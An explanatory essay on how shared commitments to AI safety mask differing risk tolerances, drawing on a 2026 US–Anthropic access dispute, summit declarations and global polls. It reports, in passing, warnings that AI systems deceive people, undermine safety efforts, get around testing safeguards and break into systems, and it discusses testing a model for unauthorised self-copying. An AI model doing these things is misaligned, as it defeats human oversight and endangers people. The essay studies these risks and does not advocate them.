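# Does agreement on AI safety hide disagreement about acceptable risk?

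## What countries can disagree about when they agree on safety

Governments, scientists and companies in many countries agree that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should be safe. They usually mean frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. How safe a model is depends on its risk, which combines how likely it is to do harm with how bad the harm would be. Hardly any useful technology is free of risk, so a government that wants safe AI still has to decide how much risk to accept in return for the benefits it expects. Two governments that both want safe AI may make this risk tradeoff very differently.

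For example, on 17 June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had lunch with the heads of several AI companies at Evian-les-Bains in France. The theme, according to WGAU's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". Five days earlier, the US government had ordered the American developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

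The European leaders did not claim that the models were harmless. French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger, then criticised their order as "strictly nationalist". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, praised US moves to make AI firms act responsibly, and argued at the same lunch that both sides would gain if the European Union could use the best models, as techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted the technology's potential to be "available for all countries", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

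The G7 leaders discussed common principles for access to AI but reached no joint declaration on it, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). Their statement on economic growth has one paragraph about AI, which asks finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss its opportunities and risks, and cyber experts to share information. The leaders set no limit on the risk that a member may accept. The US Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 at the end of the month, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

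### Three ways to refuse the same model

Everyone at that lunch could endorse a safe deployment in good faith. Their disagreement is easier to describe if we separate risk perception from risk attitude, which ordinary speech doesn't distinguish. Risk perception is how likely and how bad a person or group judges a harm to be. Risk attitude is how much benefit they demand for accepting a given amount of perceived risk. For example, a 1988 study by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg found that entrepreneurs, despite their reputation for loving risk, were no more willing than other managers to take risks. They judged the risks of their ventures to be smaller than other people did.

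That study is an illustration in the work of Weber and Hsee, in *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, who in 1998 compared how students in four countries priced financial gambles. Their starting point was a formula from Harry Markowitz's theory of investment:

net value = V − b × R

V is the expected benefit, R the perceived risk, and b the weight the decision-maker gives to risk. For an investor, the net value is the most they would pay for the gamble. A government would allow an AI model's release if the net value is positive and refuse it if the net value is negative. The numbers in the table are invented and have no natural unit; only the comparison between them matters.

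| | V | R | b | V − b × R | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country that releases | 10 | 4 | 2 | 10 − 8 = +2 | Release |
| Country that sees more danger | 10 | 6 | 2 | 10 − 12 = −2 | Refuse |
| Country that gives danger more weight | 10 | 4 | 3 | 10 − 12 = −2 | Refuse |
| Country with less to gain | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 − 8 = −2 | Refuse |

Weber and Hsee allow only R and b to differ. They assume that V is about the same for everyone, which is reasonable for a gamble with stated payoffs but not for an AI model that one country controls and others can lose access to in an afternoon. The table therefore includes a country with less to gain.

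In all four countries b is greater than zero: each counts danger as a reason against release. A general endorsement of safety commits a government to that much and no more. It fixes neither the size of b nor the values of V and R, and from outside the three refusals look identical, since each government will announce that the model is not safe enough. (Agreement can be just as misleading. A country with V = 14, R = 6 and b = 2 also arrives at +2, and theorists speak of spurious unanimity when people agree on an action out of conflicting beliefs and conflicting interests.)

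Each refusal needs a different remedy. The country that sees more danger needs evidence. If joint tests persuaded it that R is below 5, it would release the model. If they showed instead that R is 6, the country that releases should change its mind.

More evidence that R is 4 won't change the result for the country that gives danger more weight, because it already accepts that figure and still arrives at −2. The countries can still bargain over the risk, and Weber and Hsee explain why a difference in b makes this possible. Suppose one unit of risk moves from a party with b = 3 to a party with b = 2. The stricter party gains 3 and the more tolerant one loses 2, so the stricter party can pay compensation of 2.5 and leave both better off. The tolerant country might release the model first and share what it learns in return for payment. Such a deal requires risk that can be moved from one place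 to another, and the risk from a hacking tool that works everywhere can't be. In that case the parties can add safeguards. If these lower R to 3, even the stricter country reaches +1.

The country with less to gain will agree once its V rises above 8. At Evian the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models. In the formula, such access would raise a country's V.

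Arithmetically, a large enough benefit would lead any of the three countries to release the model. If V rose above 12, the country that sees more danger would release it too. But its government would still believe that R is 6, and would have accepted a danger that it thinks its partners underrate. Such an agreement probably would not survive the first accident.

Most of what the parties argued in June 2026 concerned V or R. Anthropic disputed R. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the method had exposed a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so we can only guess at its estimate of R. Merz and von der Leyen talked about Europe's V, while Macron talked about America's, warning that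 US firms could lose value if they switched off access at will. Only Anthropic came close to disputing b. It objected that the government's standard, if applied to every developer, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". This objection could hold even if the government had judged the danger correctly, because it concerns how heavily a given danger should weigh against a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

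### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives refusal a value of zero, as if keeping a model off the market could do no harm. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the French government's view that denying Mythos to allies was itself a danger, because governments needed such tools to protect their energy, water and health networks. Anthropic had developed the model to find flaws in code so that defenders could repair them, but attackers could use the same skill. If refusal has a value of −3, a release worth −2 is the better choice.

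The formula also doesn't show who bears the harm. Suppose the country that releases has V = 10, R = 4 and b = 2, but half of the risk falls on a neighbour that gets no benefit. The first country's result is now 10 − 4 = +6, so it has a stronger reason to release than before. The neighbour, with the same b, gets 0 − 4 = −4. The total is still +2, even though the neighbour is worse off.

Trust is also missing. Two governments may agree exactly on what a model could do in the wrong hands but disagree about who can be trusted with it. The American order drew the line at citizenship, while Macron wanted to draw it between democracies and authoritarian regimes. Trust matters for R as well, since a government without access to a model has to rely on what others say about the danger. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that a European Commission spokesperson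 stressed the need for "a clear picture on the potential risks" of Mythos while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still negotiating for access. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, the agency was testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic's first announcement, but had received a rival model from OpenAI within about a week of release.

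Countries can also disagree about whether harm is worse when it comes all at once. Catastrophic harm is great harm from a single event, such as many deaths at once. Diffuse harm is spread over many small events, people or years, and may add up to as much. A technology with a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people causes an average of 100 deaths a year, the same as a technology that kills 100 people every year, one at a time. If R means expected deaths, the formula treats the two alike, but many people do not. Judging the single event to be worse than the scattered deaths is called catastrophe aversion. Some countries quantify that judgement in their safety rules for dangerous industries with F-N criteria, which limit how often accidents killing N or more people may occur.

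So far we have assumed that R is a single number, but with frontier AI it is often a wide range. Uncertainty in which the probabilities themselves are unknown is called ambiguity. Suppose experts can say only that R is between 2 and 6. A government that plans for the middle of the range uses 4 and releases the model, while one that plans for the worst uses 6 and refuses. The second government looks just like the country that sees more danger, but its experts may hold the same beliefs as everyone else's. A new study with a best guess of 4 will not change its decision unless the study also narrows the range.

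Precaution means restricting an activity before anyone has proved that it does harm. The word describes what a government does, but not why. A government may take precautions because b is high, because it plans for the worst, or because V is low, so it has little to gain and loses little by waiting.

### From tradeoffs to thresholds

In practice, developers and regulators set thresholds in advance rather than calculate V − b × R for every model. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm they will accept. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which they require safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. They often use capability thresholds in place of risk thresholds because testers can measure an ability fairly directly, while the probability of a disaster that has never happened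 is very uncertain.

Two countries can write the same risk limit into law even if one gives danger 50% more weight than the other. Under the formula, release is worthwhile as long as the risk R stays below V divided by b, where V is the expected benefit and b is the weight given to danger. A country with V = 10 and b = 2 would set a limit of 5, and so would a country with V = 15 and b = 3. They would discover their disagreement only when the expected benefits changed. If V rose to 20 in both, the first country would want a limit of 10 and the second a limit of about 6.7.

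### Culture, public and government

"Country" in the table is shorthand for whoever decides, which is risky because a country's name can refer to at least three different things. A culture is a body of long-standing customs and beliefs; it can cross borders, and one state can contain several. A public is the population of a country, whose average opinion a pollster can estimate. A government is a small number of office-holders who act under particular laws, alliances and commercial pressures, and who may not do what the public wants.

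The June export order does not show that Americans fear AI more than the French do. An administration issued it on 12 June, citing national security, over the protests of an American company, and dropped it by the end of the month. American culture did not change in those weeks. Macron's plea for access doesn't show what French people think either.

Even a real difference between two publics may not be cultural. Weber and Hsee contrast explanations based on custom with explanations based on present circumstances. China and Poland in the 1990s, for example, were both moving from a planned to a market economy. If the rewards an economy offers for taking risks shape people's attitudes, then Poles and Chinese should have resembled each other and differed from Americans and Germans, whatever their customs. Comparing national averages is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The study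 also surveyed university students in large cities, who are easy to recruit but unlikely to represent a whole nation.

### What each kind of evidence can measure

A signed statement shows that its signatories put b above zero, and sometimes which harms they have in mind, but it doesn't measure any of the three quantities.

Opinion polls can measure V and R if pollsters ask separately how much good and how much harm people expect. The two answers aren't fully independent, though. Psychologists have found that people who like an activity tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, so answers about danger partly reflect enthusiasm. Polls also can't measure b unless they ask what people would give up for safety.

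Measuring b requires seeing what people will give up. In a choice experiment, researchers offer options that differ in benefit and risk, and infer the rate at which respondents trade one for the other. This yields b if respondents believe the stated risks. If respondents privately think the risks are twice as high, the researchers will mistake a difference in R for a difference in b, because choices depend only on the product of b and R. Laboratory studies avoid this problem by asking participants to rate how risky each option seems as well as to price it. They can separate perception from attitude better than any other method, though mostly for small sums of money.

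Governments set official limits on accidents, and these limits reveal roughly V divided by b for one industry, together with any extra weight on catastrophic harm. Thresholds for frontier AI give similar but cruder information, and companies often write them. Records of regulation contain only decisions. A ban shows that the result was below zero for those in power, and the three refusing countries in the table would all leave the same record.

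## What joint statements on AI safety commit their signatories to

Since 2023, governments, companies and scientists have signed many joint statements on AI safety, several at a series of summits that the British government began at Bletchley Park. None is a treaty, and no court can enforce them. They are still good evidence of what the signatories agree on, because negotiators argue over the wording and tend to leave out anything one of them cannot accept. If governments had agreed on how much risk to take with frontier AI, the limit would probably appear in one of these texts.

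Anyone who has to apply a limit on risk needs answers to five questions:

1. How likely may the harm be?
2. How bad is it?
3. What is the baseline? If a model helps someone make a nerve agent, does the help count when a search engine would have given the same help?
4. What cost is worth paying to avoid the harm?
5. Who decides?

A one-sentence rule can answer all five questions. Suppose a licensing authority must refuse any chemical plant that would add more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death for a neighbour, however much the plant would earn. The probability is one in a million a year, the severity is death, the baseline is the neighbour's risk without the plant, the cost is everything the plant would have earned, and the licensing authority decides.

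### Who signed and who did not

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), issued at the first summit, lists 28 countries and the European Union. The countries include rivals such as the United States and China, along with India, Brazil and Nigeria, but not Russia.

South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed voluntary promises there, which appear in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Most were American, but Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China signed too. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU then issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Chinese officials attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, as MLex (2024) reported.

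Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. China was among them, but the United States and Britain were not. A British spokesperson complained that the statement had little about global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Reuters quoted the prime minister's spokesperson as saying that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. The US government gave no immediate reason, though Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech to the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain may have refused because the statement contained too little about governance, and the United States because it pointed towards too much regulation.

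Both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations, including the United States, China, the EU and Britain. The total later reached 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

Two narrower groups formed in the autumn of 2026. The leaders of Norway and Finland head the list of signatories to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission, and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. On 9 November, Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister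 of Canada, 2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), from the following day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. Of the two copies, only the Dutch one includes "verification" among the matters that need immediate results.

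The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Governments have signed six texts, but only those of Bletchley and New Delhi have both US and Chinese signatures.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly resolved to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states and starting in Geneva in July 2026. The resolution provides for a summary by the co-chairs rather than a declaration for states to sign, so attending does not commit a government to anything about risk.

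Scientists and public figures can sign stronger statements than governments can because their signatures don't bind a country. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading computer scientists and policy experts, mainly from China and North America. Their fourth meeting, in July 2025, ended with the Shanghai Consensus. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists among its signatories the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying. Two months later, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used to do.

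### Five questions, few answers

The table applies the five questions to each text. Words in quotation marks are the signatories' own.

| Text | Probability | Severity | Baseline | Cost worth paying | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | "Serious, even catastrophic" | No | No | Each country |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | No | "Severe" | No | The whole model, if it exceeds the company's limit | Each company, with advice |
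| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | No | "Severe", with two examples | Hinted at | No | Governments with companies, later |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | No | No | No | No | Not stated |
| Shanghai Consensus, 2025 | No | Escape from human control | No | Safety research, amount open | Not settled |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | No | "Universally unacceptable" | No | No | Governments, by agreement |
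| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | Each country |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 (its mandate) | No | No | No | No | Not stated |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | No | "Serious risks" | No | Testing before release, length open | Perhaps a new institution |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | "Serious harm" | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" | National authorities |

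No joint statement on AI safety commits its signatories to a probability of harm. Several commit them to a level of severity, but usually describe it only with an adjective. The Seoul ministers were the most specific, saying that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. "Meaningfully" suggests a baseline, since help is meaningful only if it adds to what the attackers could already do. But the ministers did not say whether to compare a new model with a textbook, a search engine or the previous model, and the choice can determine whether the model counts as a severe risk. Anthropic was arguing about the baseline in June 2026 when it said that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5.

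People who agree on how severe a harm would be can still disagree about what to do if they don't agree on how likely it is. The Shanghai signatories warned that advanced AI may deceive people and escape their control, and said that some systems already show both the ability and the inclination to undermine their makers' safety efforts. Four months later the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the Chinese industry ministry, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the think tank did so because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, though it wanted long-term monitoring. The scientists and the think tank could both endorse the phrase "serious, even catastrophic", but they would spend a safety budget very differently.

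The two governments might not even test for the same harms. The think tank observed that safety tests outside China tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests look more at whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values. A model that reliably refuses to help with weapons but gives politically forbidden answers could pass one country's tests and fail the other's, even though both governments could truthfully say they insist on safe AI.

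A red line forbids something outright, but it can still leave open how much risk is acceptable. The signatories of the Global Call want to prevent "universally unacceptable risks". This could mean that any chance of a given disaster is unacceptable, or that a chance becomes unacceptable once it is large enough. On the first reading, a government would have to ban almost every powerful model, since no developer can show that the chance is zero. On the second, it would still have to decide how large a chance to allow.

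The Shanghai scientists asked for red lines on what models do, and wanted others to be able to verify compliance. Suppose a red line forbids a model to copy itself without permission, and testers give it 3,000 independent opportunities to do so. If the chance is p each time, the model will pass every test with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. So after 3,000 clean tests the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the model would copy itself less than about once in 1,000 tries, and a model with millions of users may get far more than 1,000 tries. If a regulator reads the red line as "never", no test results can justify approving a model, so a regulator who relies on tests must decide how small a chance of unauthorised copying is acceptable.

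### Who gets to choose the number

The sixteen companies at Seoul came closest to accepting a real limit. Each promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. The company would then give up everything the model might earn.

The companies themselves decide how much risk is too much, taking advice from their home governments and others "as appropriate". A company that tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and a company that tolerates one in a hundred can both keep the promise. The companies also warned that their approaches may change as the science develops, and said they would explain any changes publicly. A strict reader will take this to mean that a company must stop when it reaches its limit, while a lenient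 reader will conclude that it may also change the limit if it gives reasons.

The Seoul ministers themselves planned to identify risk thresholds with companies and academics, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British government presented this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers' statement was ambiguous because a risk could meet the threshold for "severe" without being unacceptable. A government could treat that label as a reason to stop a release or only as a reason to examine it more closely.

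The Paris statement, nine months later, contains no threshold of either sort. Its signatories only noted the earlier voluntary commitments and went on to other priorities, such as energy, jobs and the digital divide. They wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The statement doesn't rank "open" against "safe", so a government can cite it to support either publishing model weights, the numbers that let anyone run or alter a trained model, or keeping dangerous weights locked up.

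The Bletchley Declaration can also be read in two ways. Its signatories resolved to build policies "to ensure safety in light of such risks", which a cautious minister could read as a duty to hold a model back until its developer has shown that it is safe. They also favoured regulation that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks", from which a bolder minister could infer that benefits come first and risks need only be considered. Neither minister would be breaking the agreement, because the signatories accepted that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances".

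The September 2026 call is firmer about procedure. Its signatories want mandatory testing before release and enough access for outside evaluators to judge the risks, but they do not say what result would count as failing. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but they do not name the thresholds. Some signatories may expect the states at such a meeting to order a halt, while others may expect an exchange of views.

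The Paris Call commits its signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This is demanding only if a country's authorities have written rigorous standards. If they have written none, a company could claim that it has nothing to comply with, although the sentence can also be read as obliging governments to supply the standards. The developers also promise to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, even during training, but there is no agreed point at which they must use them.

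### What the delegations wanted in 2026

The developing countries' main concern in 2026 was access. The New Delhi Declaration, reproduced in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), begins with the belief that AI will fulfil its promise only when humanity shares its benefits. Many participants hoped the summit would stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from keeping most of the gains, according to Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Security and trust are one of the declaration's seven pillars, alongside economic growth, science and wider access to AI resources. A cautious government can read security as a condition for the rest. A government with little AI of its own can reply that a model it cannot use already fails to share its benefits. Kenya and South Africa signed the September call for control, which supports stronger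 oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits.

Premier Li Qiang had made much the same case at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where he called for AI to be an international public good and offered to help poorer countries build their capacity, as Concordia AI reported. He also said that humanity should always control AI. In 2026, China endorsed the New Delhi text but not the September and November ones. These choices are consistent with an emphasis on development, but also with a simple reluctance to join lists headed by European leaders.

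The United States also endorsed the New Delhi statement and signed neither of the autumn texts, but its stated concerns were different. It based the June export order on national security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A government can hold this view and still fear AI a great deal, because it may want to decide for itself how to respond to the danger.

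European leaders talked more about oversight, but their priorities differed. After the November meeting, Macron named three: independent public assessments of the most advanced models, quicker alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers. Norway, Finland and the other September signatories put loss of control first. They pointed to AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems, and insisted that AI stay under human direction. Germany and the European Commission signed the September call without France, and neither appears among the signatories of the Paris Call, which France led afterward.

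We can learn little about signatories' attitudes to risk from these speeches and signatures. A minister from a poor country who talks about access may fear disaster as much as any European, but expect to have no say in whether it happens. In that case, asking for a share of the benefits is a better use of a short speech.

### Whether vague agreement is worth having

The day after the Paris Call, a panel from AI100, a long-running Stanford University study of AI, published an assessment of such declarations. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) reports that the panel found they have neither legal force nor any effect on norms. The panel also found that attention had moved from safety to economic gain, and that rules will work only if the United States and China cooperate. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the Paris Call had no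 means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that there were no shared risk limits.

The formula V − b × R, benefit minus weighted risk, illustrates the complaint about limits. The two countries in the earlier example differ only in the weight they give danger, which is 2 for one and 3 for the other. Both can sign a promise to prevent intolerable risk. But for a model with a benefit of 10 and a risk of 4, the first country gets a score of 2 and releases it, while the second gets −2 and refuses. Each can cite the promise to defend its decision, so signing it has not settled the only case in which they needed an agreement.

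The best reply comes from legal theory. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Cass Sunstein described how judges who hold different theories of law can still agree on the outcome of a case. Ordinary people may likewise agree to protect an endangered species while one cares about God's creation, another about medicine and a third about tourism. They would make no progress if they had to settle their philosophical differences first. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They argued that researchers and advocates worried about present harms, such as biased software, could support many of the same policies as those worried about far more powerful future systems, without resolving their disagreement.

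The same argument applies to states. Suppose our two countries consider a shared testing programme that lowers each country's result by 0.5 but finds enough faults to reduce the model's risk from 4 to 3. The tolerant country's result rises from +2 to 10 − 6 − 0.5 = +3.5, and the stricter country's rises from −2 to 10 − 9 − 0.5 = +0.5. Both gain, and both would now release the model, without having to discuss their continuing disagreement about how heavily to weigh risk.

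However, Sunstein's judges agree on a particular result and leave the theory open, while governments in most AI declarations agree on a principle, that AI should be safe, and leave the results open. Sunstein called this second kind of agreement incompletely specified. Framers of constitutions use it when they guarantee free speech without deciding which speech to protect. Courts usually decide the hard cases later, but the summits have created no body with that power, and the September signatories asked only that UN members explore one.

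Stix and Maas's argument supports the parts of the Paris Call under which governments and companies would publish test results in a standard format, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. People with very different attitudes to risk can want all of these, and anyone can check whether they happen. The argument does little to justify terms like "intolerable", "rigorous" and "where appropriate", and the critics are right about those. One can still defend such terms as a first step, since negotiators who have agreed on a vague principle may find it easier to meet again and agree on a precise one. The record since Seoul is discouraging. Ministers hoped for proposals on thresholds by February 2025, and in September 2026 another group of leaders was still referring to thresholds that nobody had set.

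Even a concrete agreement can fail if the parties' reasons for supporting it conflict rather than merely differ. For example, one government might support joint testing because it expects the tests to clear its models for export, while another supports it because it expects the tests to justify a ban. The two would not really agree, and their joint support would last only until the first results disappointed one of them, unless they had agreed beforehand on what would count as a fail.

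## What opinion polls show about AI hopes and fears across countries

Pollsters ask people how much good and how much harm they expect from AI, two things that the signatories of joint statements leave out. In September 2026, two American polling organisations each published a survey of 37 countries, less than a week apart. From the headlines alone, a reader would have learned first that most of the world expects AI to destroy jobs, and then that most of the world feels good about AI.

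The Pew Research Center questioned more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June. In *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, Lippert and colleagues (2026) stressed pessimism about jobs and inequality. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports the medians, which are the figures for the middle country when all 37 are ranked. A median of 46 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years, 9 per cent expected more, and 25 per cent were not sure. Asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, a median of 37 per cent were more concerned than excited, and 41 per cent were equally concerned and excited.

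Gallup's survey with Microsoft will eventually cover about 140 countries, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports on the first 37. Positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of them, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). In 25 countries, most people who had heard of AI thought it would improve their daily lives, and in 18 most thought it would be good for their country. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that negative feelings outnumbered positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

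Much of the conflict disappears once we look at the questions, because someone can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country and still expect it to make their own day easier. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain. One British participant was not worried personally but did worry about jobs for people early in their careers.

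Poll results also depend on the form of the answers. Gallup first tried asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, but many participants refused to choose. One Indian woman called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore switched to separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling. Suppose six people out of ten are mostly worried but a little hopeful, and the other four are only hopeful. If a pollster makes them name their stronger feeling, six say worry and four say hope. If the pollster asks about each feeling separately, all ten report hope and six report worry, so hope becomes the more common answer. Pew's question resembles Gallup's first version, with a middle answer added.

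Pew and Gallup also put their questions to different groups, as Gallup did not ask people who had never heard of AI how they felt about it. Their sets of countries differ too. Pew has figures for France, while Gallup's senior scientist had not yet seen France's results in September. Both have results for the United States, and both found more worry than enthusiasm there.

### Where people worry most

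Several other polls find more worry in rich Western countries and more hope in much of Asia and Africa. The British firm Public First asked over 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. The United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, Britain and Germany, according to GZERO Media (2026). Nigerians were the most positive, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. In Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), which uses polling data from 2025, people in China and Indonesia were among the most likely to agree with positive statements about AI. An earlier Pew survey, *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence*, also found that majorities in most of the Asian publics it covered considered AI good for society.

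People outside the West also worry about AI, although Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup told Gault that such worry "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". In Pew's 2026 survey, 52 per cent of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, the same share as in the United States. South Koreans were as likely as Australians to expect job losses, and more likely than people in any other country surveyed to think that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor. But 21 per cent of South Koreans were more excited than concerned, compared with 9 per cent of Americans.

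GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* contains more exceptions. The firm surveyed 33 countries and territories online in July and August 2025 and reported on Generation Z, roughly those born between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. The share who called the dangers of AI a "very serious" problem was 40 per cent in India and the United States, 39 per cent in Indonesia and South Africa, 16 per cent in the Netherlands and 13 per cent in China. The table compares some of these figures with Pew's. The two surveys cover different age groups and years, so only large gaps mean much.

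| | Expect fewer jobs (Pew, adults, 2026) | Call AI's dangers "very serious" (GlobeScan, Generation Z, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 76% | 34% |
| South Korea | 76% | 21% |
| United States | 71% | 40% |
| Canada | 61% | 27% |
| Britain | 61% | 30% |
| France | 60% | 18% |
| Nigeria | 26% | 28% |

People can be calm about AI without being keen on it. Only 12 per cent of young Japanese people called AI's dangers very serious, the joint lowest figure in GlobeScan's list, but people in Japan were also among the least likely to agree with the AI Index's positive statements. It is also common to be both positive and nervous about AI. Across the countries in the AI Index, 59 per cent of people thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 52 per cent said such products made them nervous. These figures total 111 per cent, so at least 11 per cent of people must have held both views.

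Worry about jobs can reverse the pattern. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed a survey that asked about 42,000 adults in 29 countries how worried they were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. The share who were worried ranged from 43 per cent in Finland to 82 per cent in the Philippines. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports similar differences in another survey, with net concern at +61 in the Philippines and +40 in India but −44 in Sweden. Yet when Pew asked Filipinos whether AI would mean more or fewer jobs, their most common answer was "not sure".

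The most likely explanation is that people were answering different questions. Pew asked what people expected to happen, while the other pollsters asked how worried they were, which also depends on how bad the loss would be. A Swede who expects jobs to disappear may worry less than a Filipino who is unsure, because the Swede can count on unemployment benefit and the Filipino may have much less to fall back on. The evidence on money is mixed, though. The Express Tribune's survey linked fear of job loss to financial insecurity, but S&P Global (2026) found no connection with household income among internet users in China, the United States, South Korea and India.

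National averages also hide most of the disagreement. Bautista and colleagues calculated that differences between countries account for only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in people's answers about jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery. The rest is among people in the same country. In the United States, for example, 84 per cent of AI experts but only 44 per cent of all adults expect AI to be good for medical care, according to Stanford HAI.

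### Explaining the gap

People in poorer countries may have good reason to expect fewer job losses. According to the World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, AI can affect a payroll clerk's tasks far more than a roofer's, and workers in low-income countries are much less exposed to AI. Nigerians, who split almost evenly between expecting more jobs and fewer, could be at less risk of losing work than Australians. TechSpot noted that in many middle-income countries richer and better-educated people are more likely to predict job losses, largely because poorer people more often say they don't know. A low share of pessimists may therefore partly reflect a high share of people with no opinion.

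Wealth alone can't explain the differences between countries. Japan and South Korea are rich, but in Bautista and colleagues' data their adults were consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robotic surgery. Familiarity with AI doesn't explain the rest. Several wealthy countries with many daily users are among the most worried, a finding Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", even though Gallup found that frequent users trust AI more and worry less. Gallup can't tell whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already trust it use it more.

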